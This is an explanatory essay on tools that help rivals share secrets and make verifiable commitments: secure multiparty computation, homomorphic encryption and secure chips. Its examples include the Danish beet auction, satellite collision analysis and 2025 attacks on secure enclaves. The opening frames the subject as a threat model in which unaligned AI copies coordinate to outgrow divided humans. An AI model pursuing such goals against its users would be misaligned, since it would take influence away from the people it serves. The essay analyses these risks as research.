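# AI tools for verifiable commitment and private information sharing among rivals

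## Why rivals fail to agree, and why a unified AI would not face the same costs

Rival firms and rival states often pass up agreements that would leave all of them better off. Each side hides what it knows, and neither can prove that it will keep its word. Cryptographers and chip designers have built tools relevant to both problems. Some let a party prove a fact without disclosing the evidence for it, and others let a party make a binding commitment that the other side can verify. Language models can also serve as inexpensive negotiators and auditors.

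Interest in these tools within AI safety comes partly from a worry that humans and AI systems could become competitors. Humans disagree and mistrust each other, while many copies of one AI system, or several systems with the same goals, might not. If such systems were unaligned, pursuing goals their users did not want, they could act together at once while their human opponents were still negotiating. This advantage is called the cohesion gap. The hope is that aligned AI, combined with cryptography and secure hardware, could narrow it.

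### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which humans hold 99% of the resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. Suppose the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred parties should end up with equal shares, and humans keep 99% of the influence. The assumption is that humans can "steal", meaning imitate, the AI's approach, so that for any strategy it could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group with similar resources has an equally effective one.

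The argument builds on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares always add up to one, so one player can gain only at another's expense. If the game is also symmetric, meaning that no player's position is better than another's, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares. With k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can secure at least 99% of the expected shares. The majority does this by splitting into k − 1 groups, each the size of the minority, and having each group independently follow the minority's own strategy. By symmetry, every group expects as much as the minority does, so the minority can expect no more than 1/k.

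For this to work, the majority must know what the minority is doing and be able to copy it, and Taylor pointed out that copying is not straightforward when the best move depends on a player's position. However, the 99 groups need to coordinate only internally, not with one another. Taylor considered this important because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a huge human alliance could hardly keep a shared plan secret.

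For the argument to hold, however, the humans inside each group must coordinate about as efficiently as the AI, and keep doing so. An AI with 1% of the world's resources might consist of a great many copies of the same program. A human group with equal resources would look more like a mid-sized country, full of companies and ministries that want different things. A one-off loss from bargaining would matter little. If every human group wasted a fifth of its resources once, humans would still hold almost 99% of what was left. A lasting difference in growth would matter much more. Suppose the AI's resources grow by 10% a year and the humans' by only 5%, because the humans keep losing resources to negotiation and failed deals. After a century the AI, which began with 1%, would hold slightly more than half.

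There are reasons to doubt that they would. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, includes the point that simpler goals are easier to coordinate around. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that the "assumption" might serve better as a goal, to be made true by removing the obstacles. Christiano agreed that the research goal deserved a better name. Tools that make it easier for humans to reach agreements fit that goal well.

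The fixed total is a more serious limitation, because real conflict can destroy what the parties are fighting over. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* illustrates this with a small game. Player A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both players. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and if both pass, a coin toss decides the winner. Each player values its own victory at 3 and ruin at 0. But A values a victory by B at 2, while B values a victory by A at 0. B would therefore press, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 it expects from the coin toss. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B wins even though both players had the same moves available, because B had less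 to lose from ruin.

### Private information

War destroys value in the same way, and the political scientist James Fearon starts from this cost in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If fighting is costly, then for any war there should be a settlement that both sides would have preferred beforehand. Fearon tries to explain what stops them from reaching it.

Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 100 units. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 10. A fight is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Both do better than fighting under any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and the two sides' costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, all measured as fractions of the prize, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, so its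 width equals the combined cost of fighting.

The result assumes that neither rival enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, look indivisible. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, since rivals can usually add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further, arguing that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible.

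In Fearon's account, two main obstacles remain. One is private information, something one party knows that the other cannot see and has reason to doubt when told. Suppose B does not know whether A's chance of winning is 0.6 or 0.8. A strong A, with a chance of 0.8, would get 70 from fighting and will accept nothing less. A weak A would settle for 50. If B asked, a weak A would claim to be strong to collect the extra 20 units, so B would learn nothing from the answer.

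B now has to guess whether A is strong. An offer of 70 is safe and leaves B with 30. An offer of 50 leaves B with 50 if A is weak but leads to war if A is strong, and B can expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from that war. If B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A is strong, the low offer is worth 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40, which is better than 30. A rational B will therefore make the low offer and accept a 25% risk of a war that neither side wants.

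Fearon found this pattern in July 1914. Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such warnings, writing that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." A signal is more credible if a bluffing state might not dare to send it, as with mobilising an army. But such signals work largely because they raise the risk of the war they are meant to prevent.

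A state may also have no way to prove its strength without revealing its plans, as happened to Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at about even, provided it attacked immediately. Japan had offered compromises, and Russia might have taken them more seriously if it had known what Japan knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

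### The commitment problem

The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which remains even when neither side has private information. The deal fails because one party would gain by breaking it later and cannot prove now that it won't.

The dispute could instead last ten years, with 100 units to divide each year. The winner of a war would keep everything from then on, and a war would still cost each side 10. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will be 0.8 from next year onwards. If they fight now, B expects 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 units over the decade and A expects 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590. A promise to split each year's units 60 to 40 in A's favour would give B 400 and A 600, so both should prefer it to war.

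Next year, with nine years left and A stronger, a war would be worth only 0.2 × 900 − 10 = 170 to B, so A could push B down to 170 for the rest of the decade, well below the promised 360. Both sides can foresee this. Even if A hands over all 100 units in the first year, B ends up with 270, much less than the 390 it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

Fearon gives the general condition under which B attacks in a dispute with no end date. Let p₁ and p₂ be A's chances of winning now and later, let c<sub>B</sub> be the harm a war would do to B, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight both sides give to next year compared with this one. B attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)². Roughly, the coming shift in power must be large compared with the harm to B. Powell later traced several causes of war to large, rapid shifts of this kind.

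The two sides in this example fight even though neither lies or misunderstands anything. B fears the peace it would have to accept later more than any future attack. A also loses, because it gets a war worth 590 when it could have had a deal worth 600. A rising power therefore has its own reason to want limits on what it can do later, and Fearon notes that states have sometimes given up part of their gains to avoid a preventive attack.

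The same logic distinguishes verification from enforcement. Verification shows whether a party kept a promise, while enforcement punishes breaking it or makes breaking it impossible. Before 1914, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would show restraint in the Balkans. Fearon mentions that such a promise would have been hard to monitor, but argues that it would have failed regardless, because once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy. Even perfect verification would not have protected Austria. When the injured party can still retaliate, however, the prospect of discovery may be enough to deter cheating.

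### The costs of coordination and the tools for each

Economists call the costs of making and keeping deals transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, lists learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and notes that AI agents could do all of these very cheaply. For rivals who distrust each other, it is more useful to divide the costs slightly differently, into those of finding terms, revealing facts, binding oneself, checking and enforcing. Private information mostly gets in the way of finding terms and revealing facts, while the commitment problem concerns binding, checking and enforcing.

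Each of the five has at least one tool that addresses it. AI delegates, systems that negotiate or act for one person or organisation, can consider far more possible terms than human negotiators have time for. Rivals can reveal facts safely through secure multiparty computation, a protocol by which several parties compute a result from their secret inputs and learn nothing beyond that result. A party can bind itself by handing a decision to a program whose code the other side can read. Rivals can check which program is running by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps data and code hidden from the machine's owner and can produce a signed statement identifying the program. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds digital assets and pays them out by fixed rules, can enforce a deal by taking the deposit of whoever breaks it.

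These tools overlap, and some proposals combine several. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI auditor that two organisations would hire together. They would agree on a list of questions, and the auditor would read one side's confidential files and report its answers to both, along with its confidence in the access it was given. The operator would then delete the files. Forethought expects the really useful versions to be technically hard to build because they need very high reliability. It also warns that tools for confidential agreement would work just as well for price-fixing cartels and coup plotters.

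According to *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme plan from the British state research agency ARIA, advanced cryptography is still impractical for many applications, while secure hardware can do similar jobs today with weaker guarantees. ARIA has put nearly £50m into the programme, which aims to let AI agents negotiate and verify securely on people's behalf.

### Aligned with whom?

For the purposes of bargaining, an aligned AI is one that does what its principal, whoever it acts for, wants. Shahidi and colleagues define the alignment problem similarly, as learning the principal's preferences and making sure that the agent honours them.

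A system can meet that definition without being trustworthy to a rival. If A is weak and wants to pass for strong, a perfectly aligned delegate may well tell B that A's chance of winning is 0.8. Forethought concedes that even with a neutral AI mediator, a party will sometimes benefit from misrepresenting its position. Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that aligning several powerful AI systems does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them, and that developers cannot safely leave the problem for the systems to solve. ARIA likewise treats coordination as separate from alignment, and thinks researchers can make progress on coordination even with misaligned agents.

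B therefore needs a reason to believe the figure of 0.8 that does not depend on the loyalties of A's delegate, such as a computation that A could not have rigged. Even then, B would be relying on the people who designed the protocol or built the chip, and on A having entered true figures. Residual trust is what the parties must still take on trust after using a tool, and it varies a great deal between tools.

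## Computing on rivals' secret data: the Danish beet auction and satellite collisions

Rivals could replace boasts with a calculation on both sides' real figures if they could do it without showing each other those figures. Traditionally, they would give the figures to a trusted outsider. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) removes the need for an outsider by letting the parties do the calculation together by exchanging messages. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their wealth.

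### Adding up secret numbers

Suppose three rival firms want to know how many cyberattacks they have suffered in total. Firm A has had 7, B 12 and C 5, and none will reveal its own figure. They can use additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random pieces that add up to it. The firms work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 108 counts as 7.

Firm A picks two shares at random, 40 and 55, then chooses the third, 13, so that the three add up to 108, which equals 7 modulo 101. It keeps the first share and sends the second to B and the third to C. The other two firms do the same with their own numbers.

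| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 40 | 55 | 13 | 7 |
| B's shares | 90 | 3 | 20 | 12 |
| C's shares | 61 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Column sum | 90 | 88 | 48 | 24 |

Each firm adds up the column it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums, 90, 88 and 48, come to 226, which modulo 101 is 24, the true total.

B and C can't learn anything about A's number from the shares alone. Together they hold two of A's shares, 55 and 13. If A's number were 7, the missing share would be 40, and if it were 50, the missing share would be 83. A picked its shares at random, so the two they hold give them no reason to think one number is more likely than another.

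The total still reveals some information. If B and C combine their numbers, they can subtract them from 24 and find that A had 7 attacks. A alone can work out that the other two had 17 between them. MPC hides everything except the output, so the parties must decide beforehand whether the output is safe to share. A less precise output, such as whether the total is above 20, would reveal less.

### Multiplication and homomorphic encryption

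Addition is easy because each firm can work on its own column. Multiplication is harder because the product of A's number, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and B's number, y₁ + y₂ + y₃, includes terms such as x₁y₂, and no firm holds both x₁ and y₂. To multiply two secrets, the firms therefore have to exchange more messages, disguised with fresh random numbers. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, notes that these extra rounds of messages and network delays often affect speed more than the arithmetic does.

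Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. The rivals send encrypted figures to a server, which does most of the work and returns an encrypted answer. The difficulty is that most schemes add a small random error, called noise, to each encrypted number for security, and this noise grows with every operation.

A toy scheme shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the secret key is 101. An encryption of 1 is a multiple of 101 plus a small odd number, and an encryption of 0 is a multiple of 101 plus a small even number. The small number is the noise. Whoever has the key divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. Both 308 (3 × 101 + 5) and 815 (8 × 101 + 7) are encryptions of 1. A server without the key can multiply them to get 251,020, which leaves a remainder of 35. That is odd, so the result correctly decrypts to 1, but the noise has grown from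 5 and 7 to 35. If the server multiplies by 308 again, the noise reaches 175, which is more than 101, so the remainder is 74. Because 74 is even, the key holder reads 0 instead of 1.

Real schemes use much larger numbers and can do more before they fail, but they have the same problem. Craig Gentry found a solution in 2009, called bootstrapping. *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data* (Lage, Hörmann and colleagues, 2025) describes it step by step. The user creates a new pair of keys and gives the server the old secret key, encrypted under the new public one. The server encrypts the noisy result a second time, then runs the decryption procedure inside this new layer, which removes the old layer and its accumulated noise. The server never sees the data. Bootstrapping is slow, and it works only if the scheme can handle more operations than decryption requires.

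Several rivals can each hold a piece of the secret key, so that nobody can decrypt the answer without the others.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

In January 2008, Danish farmers used MPC to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the auction, which they believe was the first large-scale practical use of MPC.

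Several thousand farmers in Denmark grew beets, and all sold to one company, Danisco. Their contracts gave them the right and the duty to deliver a certain amount. When the EU cut its support for beet production, the contracts urgently needed to move to the farms that could grow beets most profitably. A national auction could do this by finding the price at which the amount farmers offered to sell matched the amount others wanted to buy.

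Farmers had good reason not to let Danisco run the auction, because their bids would have revealed how productive their farms were and what they could afford while Danisco was renegotiating the pricing scheme with them. But nobody could hold the auction without Danisco, because it administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts to it. Hiring a consultancy as a neutral auctioneer would have been very expensive.

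The solution was for Danisco, the growers' association DKS, and the research project that had developed the system to act as the auctioneer together. Each ran one server and held one share of every bid. They used Shamir secret sharing, which hides a number as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each server's share was another point on the line. It takes two points to find where the line crosses, so any two servers could have read a bid by pooling their shares, but no server could read one alone. Multiplying two hidden numbers turns the lines into a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so all three servers had to take part and then send each other new shares.

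Farmers could state how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The servers added up supply and demand at every price without opening any bids, then compared the two totals at the middle price. If demand was higher, the price that balanced them had to be in the upper half of the range, so the servers compared again in the middle of that half, and about 12 comparisons were enough to find it. They could safely publish each result because anyone who knows the final price can work it out. Beyond that, they revealed only the price and how much each farmer would trade at it.

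1,229 farmers took part, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. Three ordinary laptops did the calculation, which involved about 9 million numbers. In an online survey, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important. Danisco and DKS were satisfied, and the auction ran successfully a second time.

MPC probably also saved the organisers a negotiation. With a conventional system, Danisco and the growers would have had to agree on who could see the bids and who would be responsible for a leak. Bogetoft and colleagues think that a dispute over these questions could have stopped the project. They also concede that security was not the only attraction, since Denmark needed an exchange and a research team was offering to build one for free. The auction therefore doesn't show that MPC was commercially viable.

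The design also assumed that all three organisations would follow the protocol, even if they were curious about the bids. Cryptographers call such parties semi-honest. Bogetoft and colleagues worked out how to guard against farmers who tampered with the bidding software, but judged the risk too small to justify the extra cost.

### Satellite collisions

In February 2009 an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a Russian one, Cosmos 2251, destroying both. According to Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions*, ground telescopes had suggested that they would miss each other, but onboard data from even one of the satellites would have indicated otherwise. Operators keep such data secret because companies worry about exposing what their satellites can do and governments worry about national security.

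Both sides lose if their satellites collide, which makes this a good test of whether privacy alone is holding back cooperation. The calculation needs each satellite's expected position at the closest approach and the uncertainty in that position. Lage and colleagues combine the two uncertainties into one bell curve and measure how much of it falls inside a disc whose radius is the sum of the satellites' radii:

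P = 1/(2πσ<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>z</sub>) ∬ exp(−½(x²/σ<sub>x</sub>² + z²/σ<sub>z</sub>²)) dx dz

Here σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>z</sub> are the combined uncertainties in two directions, and the disc lies at the predicted distance between the satellites. The integral has no exact solution, so a computer has to approximate it in small steps. Ordinary software saves time by taking smaller steps only where the curve is steep. A server working on encrypted data can't detect the steep parts, so Lage and colleagues use steps of a fixed size.

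Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, showed that secure multiparty computation could be used to analyse possible satellite collisions without revealing operators' private data. The US defence research agency DARPA had also been funding work on this since 2010. As that programme was ending, Scientific American reported that the calculation took 90 seconds, compared with milliseconds without encryption. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, built a version that two operators can run between themselves, which took a few minutes on a laptop.

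The most developed system is ShareSat, which the Estonian company Cybernetica is building with the European Space Agency. *Decade of Advancement* (Valdma and Veskus, 2025) describes it as an extension of a prototype the company published in 2015. ShareSat splits the orbital data among three servers. Operators learn which satellites are involved, the probability of a collision and the time of closest approach.

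Varkel tested one step of the process, estimating where a satellite is between two recorded positions. The targets, based on the agency's error margins, were 1 metre for position and 1 millimetre per second for velocity. Drawing a straight line between two points gave an average error of about 15 kilometres. Fitting a curve through four points reduced the error to 22 metres, and using six points reduced it to 3 centimetres. Using six points also met the velocity target in at least 99% of cases. Each estimate took about 16 milliseconds. ShareSat takes about seven minutes to fully analyse one close approach.

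Seven minutes per pair is fast enough to check a single warning, since operators often have days to plan a manoeuvre, but much too slow to check every satellite against every other. The 11,000 active satellites form about 60 million pairs, which would take one set of servers around 800 years. Operators would have to use public tracking data to find the risky pairs first.

Operators do not seem to have adopted any of this. Scientific American found nobody using DARPA's protocols. The four largest satellite communications companies were instead giving their data to a trusted firm, Analytical Graphics, which warned them of risks. In October 2025, Cybernetica (2025) described ShareSat as validated only in the lab and was looking for a company or agency to build it into a working service.

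One reason may be that the existing arrangement is good enough for companies willing to trust the same firm. Another is that the early systems may have been protecting the wrong data. Brandon, Stillman and colleagues point out in *The Final Security Frontier* that anyone with a good ground station can already measure a satellite's position. The sensitive part is the covariance matrix, a table describing how uncertain the satellite's measurements are. A rival can use it to work out how good the sensors are. Keeping only that part secret would also take less computation.

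### Recent government projects and current costs

Varkel mentions that Estonian government agencies used Cybernetica's software to study linked education and tax records, but those agencies belong to the same state. A project for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is closer to the case of separate governments. It is meant to let statistical organisations and their partners produce joint statistics without access to each other's confidential data. Cybernetica has delivered a full specification and a small prototype, but not yet a working system.

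Speed is no longer the main obstacle for simple calculations. In 2026, Brandon and colleagues tested MPC on radiation-tolerant computers of a kind satellites could carry. Calculating how two satellites could avoid each other took 7.38 seconds, assuming both followed the protocol. A calculation for three satellites jointly inspecting an object took 0.28 seconds on the same assumption. Protection against satellites that actively cheat raised this to 2.7 seconds.

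Complex calculations are much slower under cryptographic protection. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, report that running a language model this way takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). At 200 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take more than five hours. Rivals whose questions require understanding language will probably use trusted execution environments, which are far faster but require trust in the chip.

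### False inputs, fixed questions and quitting

MPC computes correctly on whatever numbers the parties enter, but a weak state could still enter 0.8 as its chance of winning a war. The beet auction and the satellite projects mostly avoid this problem because the parties have their own reasons to be truthful. A farmer who lies may have to buy contracts he doesn't want, and an operator who enters a false orbit gets a useless warning.

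A satellite operator might still lie, entering a series of invented orbits to work out from the changing collision risk where a rival's satellite is. To prevent this, the operators would need a way to authenticate the data, such as a signature from a tracking station, and they would then have to trust the station.

The parties must also agree on the exact calculation before they start, and usually express it as a series of additions and multiplications. They can't ask a follow-up question if the answer surprises them. In the auction, for example, Danisco and DKS needed a rule for what to do if no price made supply exactly equal demand. That rule was easy enough to agree on, but rivals who want to know whether a treaty is fair would first have to agree on a formula for fairness, which may be as difficult as agreeing on the treaty.

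The third limit is that one party can learn the answer and keep it from the others. In the cyberattack example, C could wait until A has published 90 and B has published 88, and then withhold its own 48. Only C would know that the total is 24. If C instead published 50, the others would believe that the total was 26. Hemenway and colleagues show how to detect false messages by attaching authentication codes to the data, but no such code can force C to publish.

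Better protocols can reduce this problem but can't remove it in general. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved this for two parties who want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. At some point one party knows more about the result than the other and can bias it by quitting then. Adding rounds makes the possible bias smaller, but never zero. The same applies to larger groups if half or more of the members might cheat. Cryptographers have since found particular calculations that two parties can complete fairly, but no method works for every calculation.

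How much this matters depends on what a party gains by being the only one with the answer. A satellite operator gains nothing by keeping a collision warning from the other operator, but a negotiator could gain an advantage. If two states use MPC to find a price that both would accept, the first to see the result could break off, blame a technical fault and go back to bargaining with a much better idea of how far the other side will go. A state might accept this risk if quitters lost a large deposit, but then somebody would have to hold the deposit and decide who had quit.

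An honest majority solves the problem more directly. With the Danish method of sharing, any two of the three servers can open a result, so one that refuses to cooperate can't keep the answer to itself. But with homomorphic encryption, if every party holds an essential piece of the key, Lage and colleagues warn that nobody can read the result when one party is unreachable. They suggest a separate key for each pair of operators, so that one absence does not hold up everyone else.

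### What AI codebreaking changes

Cryptographers trust most codes because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. AI can now do some of that work much faster. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

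HAWK is based on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in the grid that nobody had exploited. Breaking the smallest version now takes about 2<sup>38</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>64</sup>, or 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and the attack does not work on lattice cryptography in general.

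Checking such discoveries can take longer than making them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running it. The same model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but that attack would take far too much computation to run. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct.

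A more serious announcement followed on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

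The companies told the US government first, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. This is a sensible way to protect the public, but it complicates deals between rivals. A side with stronger AI may be able to read messages that the other side believes are secure. The weaker side can't easily tell whether its rival can do this, so it may turn down even a safe protocol.

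Some MPC protocols are more exposed than others. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) note in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that MPC's security can come from mathematical assumptions, from parties not colluding, or from both. Homomorphic encryption and the two-party satellite protocol each rely on a mathematical problem being hard. If AI solves that problem, the inputs are exposed, including those from past calculations if someone kept the messages. Most homomorphic encryption relies on lattice problems related to those behind the main post-quantum standards, so the December announcement is no reason to think that AI has broken it, though further progress against lattice problems would be.

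The security of secret sharing does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. B and C's two shares of A's number fit every possible value equally well, so there is no code for an AI to break, however capable it is. If most of the parties are honest and have secure channels between them, they can compute any function this way, but two rivals on their own generally can't. Adding a third party that won't collude with either side therefore protects the rivals against both codebreaking and one of them quitting, but they have to find one they both trust. Danisco and the farmers had a university research project to fill that role, while two hostile states may have no comparable third party.

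Real systems also combine secret sharing with ordinary encryption. In the beet auction, the farmers' computers encrypted the shares before sending them, and a web server stored the encrypted shares in a database until the auction closed. Anyone who copied that database and later broke the encryption could read every bid. Post-quantum encryption would reduce this risk, and delivering the shares by hand would avoid it.

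An attacker may be able to exploit software flaws instead of breaking the cryptography. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, including major cryptographic libraries. Breaking into two of the three beet servers would have revealed as much as collusion between their owners. The risk is greater if all the servers run the same program, because one flaw could expose all of them. Since MPC protocols are public, each party can write its own software, and rivals who fear a capable AI attacker have good reason to do so.

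## Secure chips as a shared root of trust, and the 2025 attacks on them

Rivals who find secure multiparty computation too slow can send their secrets to a single computer with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't look into. They still don't have to trust each other, but they all have to trust the chip's maker.

### Isolation, encryption and attestation

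Whoever runs an ordinary server can read everything on it. Cloud companies divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, and a control program called the hypervisor can normally read and change the memory of all of them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server TEE treats the hypervisor as an attacker. Intel's comparable systems are SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine.

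Isolation in AMD's design depends on a table that records the owner of each four-kilobyte block of memory and the address where the block should appear. If the hypervisor moves a block or swaps in an old copy, the processor's check against the table fails. The virtual machine then gets an error and can shut itself down.

The processor also encrypts everything it sends to the memory chips, using a different key for each virtual machine. A small security processor on the same piece of silicon generates these keys, and the hypervisor cannot read them.

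These protections are of little use to a rival who can't tell whether they are switched on. Attestation provides the evidence. As the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the machine's starting contents. It works through the contents block by block and includes the previous result at each step, so changing a single byte or loading the blocks in a different order gives a different hash. A remote party then sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip signs the two together. Duddu and He write this as

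σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(Hash(code), nonce)

where sk is a secret key that only the chip holds. Without the nonce, the owner could attest the agreed program once, replace it with another, and keep sending out the old signature.

### The chain of trust

The signature is meaningful only if it comes from a real chip. An AMD processor derives its signing key from secrets fused into the silicon at the factory and the version numbers of its firmware (internal software). AMD issues a certificate for that key, signed with a key for the whole processor family, and signs the family key with its root key. Anyone checking a signature follows this chain up to the root and has to trust whoever is responsible for each link.

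| Link | What a rival checks | Who must be honest and competent |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The hash matches the agreed code | Whoever inspected the code for flaws and back doors |
| Signed report | The chip's key produced the signature | AMD's chip designers and firmware writers, and whoever can physically reach the machine |
| Chip's key | AMD's family key signed the certificate | The factory, and AMD's staff who handle the chips' secrets |
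| Root key | It matches a copy obtained safely beforehand | AMD, which must guard the key and certify only real chips |

Asad and colleagues describe this as swapping trust in many parties for trust in one. They also mention that this trust failed on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, when researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the secret behind a chip's signing keys, which was enough to forge reports. AMD patched the flaw that gave them access.

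The hash in the report identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe, so a program with a back door still produces a valid report. The hash also covers only what the machine loaded at the start, not anything it later reads from a disk or downloads. Rivals therefore need to inspect the code and make sure that it can't load anything else later.

### How two rivals would check a program

Suppose again that A and B dispute 100 units. A will accept no less than 50 and B no less than 30, and neither wants to disclose its minimum. They agree on a short program that takes both minimums and outputs only whether the sum is 100 or less. They rent a server with a TEE from a cloud company.

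Both sides read the program's source code, and each uses it to build the virtual machine's starting contents on its own computer. The two builds should have the same hash. This requires a build process that always produces identical files from the same source, and some of the firmware that cloud companies use has no such process.

The cloud company starts the program inside the TEE. The program creates a pair of encryption keys, keeps the private key in protected memory and publishes the public key. B sends a nonce, and the program hashes it together with the public key. The program puts this hash in the AMD report, which has 64 bytes for data of the program's choice. The chip then signs the whole report.

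B follows the certificate chain to AMD's root key and compares the program's hash with B's own. It also checks that the firmware is recent and that debugging mode, which would let outsiders see the program's data, is off. The nonce shows that the report is new. Because the report also covers the public key, B knows that only the attested program can read what B encrypts with that key.

A does the same with its own nonce. The two sides should also compare the public keys they received, in case the server has connected them to different copies of the program. Then they send their figures. The program adds 50 and 30 and tells both that a deal is possible.

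A can still enter a false minimum, as it could with secure multiparty computation. A TEE also can't force the server to deliver the answer. The hypervisor controls the network connection and the power, so a dishonest operator could let the answer reach A and block it from reaching B.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers disclosed three attacks on TEEs. In all three, the attacker needs physical access to a server to fit a small device between its memory and its motherboard. TEE.fail, the most far-reaching of the three, also requires control of the operating system's core (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

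The attacks exploit the way server chips encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical. Someone watching the memory can therefore learn about the data from repetitions, and someone who can replace the encrypted data can restore an old version without the processor detecting it.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that cost less than €50 to access memory protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with older DDR4 memory. The same team had published a similar attack in 2024, and the chip makers had responded with new firmware checks. According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the new device defeated those checks.

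The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key that SGX uses to sign attestations on DDR4 servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on TEEs, says the attack takes under 45 minutes and the equipment costs under $1,000. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and received the secret that protects that network's data.

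The same researchers then extended the work to the newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report building their equipment from second-hand parts, again for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report for any program on any computer, even with no protection running. One forged report had nonsense in place of the program's hash and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

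Nvidia's protection for AI chips failed as a result. Chuang and colleagues combined the forged Intel reports with a genuine Nvidia attestation from someone else's computer. Applications built on a toolkit called dstack then passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads without any protection.

On AMD's newest processors, the team took keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even with a feature that AMD had added to stop earlier attacks of this type. The attack damaged attestation more on Intel's chips because SGX and TDX hold their attestation key in main memory, where such an attack can reach it (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). AMD's security processor signs the attestation reports itself, but stealing the program's own private key would be enough to expose B's figure in the example above.

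### What the companies fixed, and what broke next

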